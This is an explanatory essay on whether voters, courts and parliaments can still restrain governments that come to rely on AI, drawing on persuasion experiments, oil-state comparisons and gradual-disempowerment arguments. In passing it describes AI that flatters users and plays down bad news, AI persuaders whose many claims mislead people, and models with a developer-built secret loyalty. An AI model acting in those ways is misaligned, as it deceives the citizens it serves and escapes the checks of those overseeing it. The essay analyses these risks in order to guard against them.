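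The United Arab Emirates has larger plans for AI in government. Abu Dhabi said in January 2025 that it would spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) on digital government and automate all its processes by 2027. In April the federal cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft and revise laws, and said it expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. In June the prime minister said that an AI system would join the cabinet as an adviser in January 2026. These announcements don't show how often officials accept the AI's advice. The country also can't be used to test whether elections restrain a government that runs on AI, because its hereditary rulers don't depend on elections.

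Governments' everyday use of AI is easier to document. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 officials with an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day, but the business department's own evaluation found no robust evidence that the assistant had made its staff more productive.

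Even good advice from an AI system may change little. Bullock and colleagues cite a field test in which an AI system identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department still acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up the warnings. As far as the public record shows, ministers in these democracies and their successors could still overrule their AI systems or switch them off.

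### Can voters judge the results?

Voters already find it hard to separate a government's competence from its luck. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to make this harder, because laws could become too complex for people to follow and reviewing the government's decisions might require another AI. AI could also change policy much faster. A government that altered one rule a day would make about 1,460 changes in a four-year term, and each voter would have one vote to judge them all.

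People can notice a hospital's long waiting list without understanding every rule. AI may also be easier to check than an official. A court could rerun the system on the same benefit claim with only the name changed and see whether the answer changed, which it can't do with an official.

Two scandals over older automated systems suggest that courts and parliaments can correct such systems better than voters can. Dutch tax officials, who used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, but the prime minister's party gained a seat at the election two months later. In Australia, an automated scheme demanded repayments from several hundred thousand welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The government won re-election in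 May 2019 while the scheme was running, and stopped using its central method that November, when it was about to lose a court case.

Both governments had harmed a minority that many other voters never met. An AI that tried to please most voters could do the same.

### AI that talks to voters

A government can win voters' approval by serving them better or by persuading them. AI seems to be very good at persuading people, at least for a short time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A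 control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's additional effect (points) |
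|---|---:|---:|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters then practised for eight hours with a tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them. Their effect rose by about one point, which could be due to chance. The gap closed only when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to about 55 words instead of nearly 300. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

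The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were giving them false information. If citizens judge a government partly by what its AI tells them, the people who build and run the AI will largely determine how accurate that information is.

Persuasion also affected what people did. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

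But most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

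How far a campaign's AI could move public opinion depends on its timing and reach. By a rough calculation, if it talked to one voter in ten the day before an election, and each conversation had the full effect, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points. If it held the same conversations ten months earlier, the remaining shift on election day would be only about 0.2 points. A change in someone's opinion about a policy also doesn't necessarily change their vote, and an opposition party could use AI too.

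A governing party would have an advantage that the experiments didn't test. If people used the government's AI to claim benefits, renew passports and file taxes, the party could reach nearly everyone through it many times a year, without having to persuade anyone to start a political conversation. It would matter less that the effect of each conversation fades, because the party could keep renewing it. Countries could limit this by forbidding official assistants to argue for government policy, much as many already restrict campaigning by civil servants.

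### Do governments need their citizens?

Voters also rely on the government to obey the result. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections are only the visible reason states serve their people, and that states also need citizens to pay taxes, work, and serve in the army and police. In the United States, workers have received roughly 60 per cent of national income for over a century, so a government that impoverishes its workers also damages its own finances. If AI did most of the work, tax revenue would come mainly from AI profits, and the government would lose less by neglecting its citizens.

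Soldiers and police can restrain a government by helping to overthrow it if it harms the people they come from, or by refusing particular orders. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. Within three hours, members had got in and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it gave some of the credit for the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. An automated force might have cleared the chamber before members could vote.

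Duvenaud goes further and argues that competition itself produced democracy. In his account, countries that educated their people and gave them political rights had stronger economies and armies, so others had to follow. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin. If AI could do all the work and fighting, rights would no longer bring that advantage. They might even become a handicap, because millions of people without jobs could protest all day, and a government that tolerated the protests might fall behind one that didn't. In International Studies Quarterly (2024), Morgan MacInnes and others made the related argument that a seemingly useful technology can make people worse off by helping less equal states compete.

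In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only the last two hundred or so. Garfinkel explains the change using a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Landowners feared democracy because poor voters could divide up their estates. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners benefit when the state educates workers. Factory owners also had more to fear from refusing reform, since workers in cities could strike, riot or resist conscription. Full automation would make strikes pointless and might make riots easy to suppress. It would also leave many people dependent on welfare payments, so the rich would have more to lose from giving them the vote.

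Garfinkel estimated a roughly 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live in democracies than today. He said he hadn't worked the figure out very rigorously, and one reader objected that he had offered no statistics on how often centuries-long trends later reverse. The researcher Moritz von Knebel (2026) also argues, in *Tearing at the Seams?*, that modern democracy arose under unusual conditions that may not continue.

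The historical evidence for these arguments is mixed, because some states have needed their people badly and still denied them power. The Soviet Union needed tens of millions of workers and soldiers to defeat Germany but gave them no free elections. The German Empire had conscription and excellent schools, but its emperor chose the chancellor. Exposure to the Thirty Years' War led rulers to strengthen their armies and dismantle parliaments.

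Pensioners have political power even though the state hardly needs them. Most don't work or fight, and many pay little tax. Since 2011 Britain has usually raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent, and few politicians dare to change this because pensioners vote in large numbers. This is good evidence that votes can protect people who have no economic leverage. But pensioners also have the support of workers who expect to retire themselves, and of soldiers and judges who would defend an election result. If AI replaced all of those people, votes would have to protect people without that support.

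### The comparison with oil states

Rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing work, offer a partial test of what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: oil governments could tax lightly and spend generously, they could afford more repression, and oil-based growth changed society less than industrial growth did.

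Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged this finding. Countries that produce oil may differ from others in ways that would have made them authoritarian anyway, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases starting before the country produced any oil. They did not find that countries became less democratic as they came to depend on oil, and some of their results suggested that oil helped democracy.

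Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and received the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democratic since about 1980.

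That reply is persuasive, and suggests that the effect of AI profits would depend on who collects them. If AI companies shifted their profits abroad, the government would not become a rentier state, though it might run out of money. The finding also mostly concerns dictatorships that stay dictatorships, so it is weaker evidence on whether an established democracy would collapse. Norway was democratic before it found oil and still is, but its people still pay most of the taxes.

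Alaska is a closer comparison, because oil paid for most of the state's budget for decades. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and each resident receives a yearly dividend from a state oil fund. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016, to roughly $1,000. Two years later he abandoned his campaign for re-election, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising larger payments. Voters who paid no income tax could still punish a governor. But no governor of Alaska could have cancelled the election, because he would have had to defy the federal government.

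Kuwait depends on its citizens for even less. It has no personal income tax, and foreigners make up about two-thirds of its population and do most of its private-sector work. The government provides citizens with jobs, subsidies and free health care. Citizens also elected a parliament that often obstructed ministers, until the emir dissolved it in May 2024 and suspended it for up to four years. Kuwaitis are still well off, so losing political power doesn't necessarily make people poor.

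AI would be a harder test than oil of whether elections can restrain a government, because it could replace workers and soldiers as well as taxes. Kuwait's emir has oil revenue but still needs people to run his ministries and guard his palace.

### Could voters use AI too?

Tom Davidson of Forethought agrees that states might neglect citizens whose work has no value, but doubts that this would leave everybody powerless. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI reliably does what people want, company owners and officeholders will keep their power. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose it, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He grants that power could become concentrated in a small group of owners, executives and officials, so his argument offers little reassurance to voters outside that group.

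Davidson's main reply on behalf of ordinary voters is that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. It could read a thousand-page law overnight and tell a nurse how the law would affect her pension. Few voters now take the trouble to study policy, and AI could remove almost all of that effort.

People would still have to want an honest adviser. During the pandemic, people in three countries preferred foreign figures that fitted what they already thought of their government. In the most pessimistic scenario Davidson considers plausible, companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down bad news, and most people prefer it. Even if a personal AI helps someone learn precisely how the government is ignoring her, she still needs a court or an election to do something about it.

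Another reply is that people could deal with these problems as they appear, since they would develop gradually and AI could help solve them. Hungary gives this some support, because voters removed Viktor Orbán in 2026 even though his party had rewritten the electoral rules and its allies controlled much of the press. But Orbán still needed Hungarians to pay taxes and staff the police. Gradual change is easy to reverse only while those who lose from it keep the means to do so, and the shift to AI-run government would remove those means. Incumbents who can block reform would then have less reason to allow it.

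Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. He thinks people are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to let a better-motivated and more capable AI govern could be a grave mistake. He compares it to leaving big decisions to a ten-year-old. If the AI is as good as he supposes, a country could gain a great deal. But voters would first need to know that it was, and if they were wrong, they could correct the mistake at an election only if they could still take the power back. A government could let AI decide more while keeping that option, for example by giving it authority over one ministry at a time, for a fixed period that ends unless parliament renews it.

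### AI for parliaments and courts

Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, not only the government, to have the most capable AI. She thinks this would help in many scenarios, because people can't resist a concentration of power they don't notice. Her proposal also fits the Dutch and Australian cases, where people outside the government exposed the errors.

Access would help less if everyone used the same model. A parliament that checked the government's AI with another copy of the same model might miss errors both copies shared, or any secret loyalty its developer had built in. Parliaments would do better to use models from several companies and pay experts to test them. Parliaments would also need the authority to act on what they found, as the tax department's unused fraud warnings suggest.

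### Taxes that keep governments dependent

A tax on AI could replace the revenue that governments now get from workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show how much revenue is at risk:

maximum labour tax revenue as a share of output = L / (1 + εL)

L is workers' share of national income, and ε measures how strongly taxable income from work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 per cent of output when workers earn 60 per cent of national income, but less than 10 per cent when they earn 10 per cent.

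Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, which cloud computing companies would help verify. A 10 per cent surcharge on $1 billion of AI services sold to consumers would raise $100 million. The country where people use the AI would collect the money, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit too.

The tax would fund the government without making it depend on its citizens. Officials could collect it from a few large companies, much as an oil state collects royalties. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies and taxing the dividends would spread wealth more widely, but a government can seize shares and keep the dividends. Hadshar points out that nobody can seize a person's ability to work in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues add that if people live on payments from the state, the state gains economic power over them. Taxes could therefore prevent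 poverty and a budget crisis, but they can't replace the leverage workers have now.

### Limits on automated force

Military rivalry makes it hard for countries to keep human soldiers rather than replace them with machines. Kulveit and colleagues warn that safeguards that sacrifice a lot of value create an incentive to evade them, and that if only some countries adopt them, the countries with the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least power. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a United Nations resolution on further talks about autonomous weapons, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Those talks mainly concern war, not the force a government would need at home to ignore an election.

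A country could automate its air defences and still require human officers, under more than one chain of command, to carry out arrests and guard parliament and the vote count. Human officers would cost more than robots, but using them would hardly weaken the country against a foreign rival, so competition between states gives governments little reason to drop the requirement. The pressure to drop it would come mainly from leaders who wanted a police force that couldn't refuse their orders, and parliament would have to pass the requirement before those leaders had such a force.
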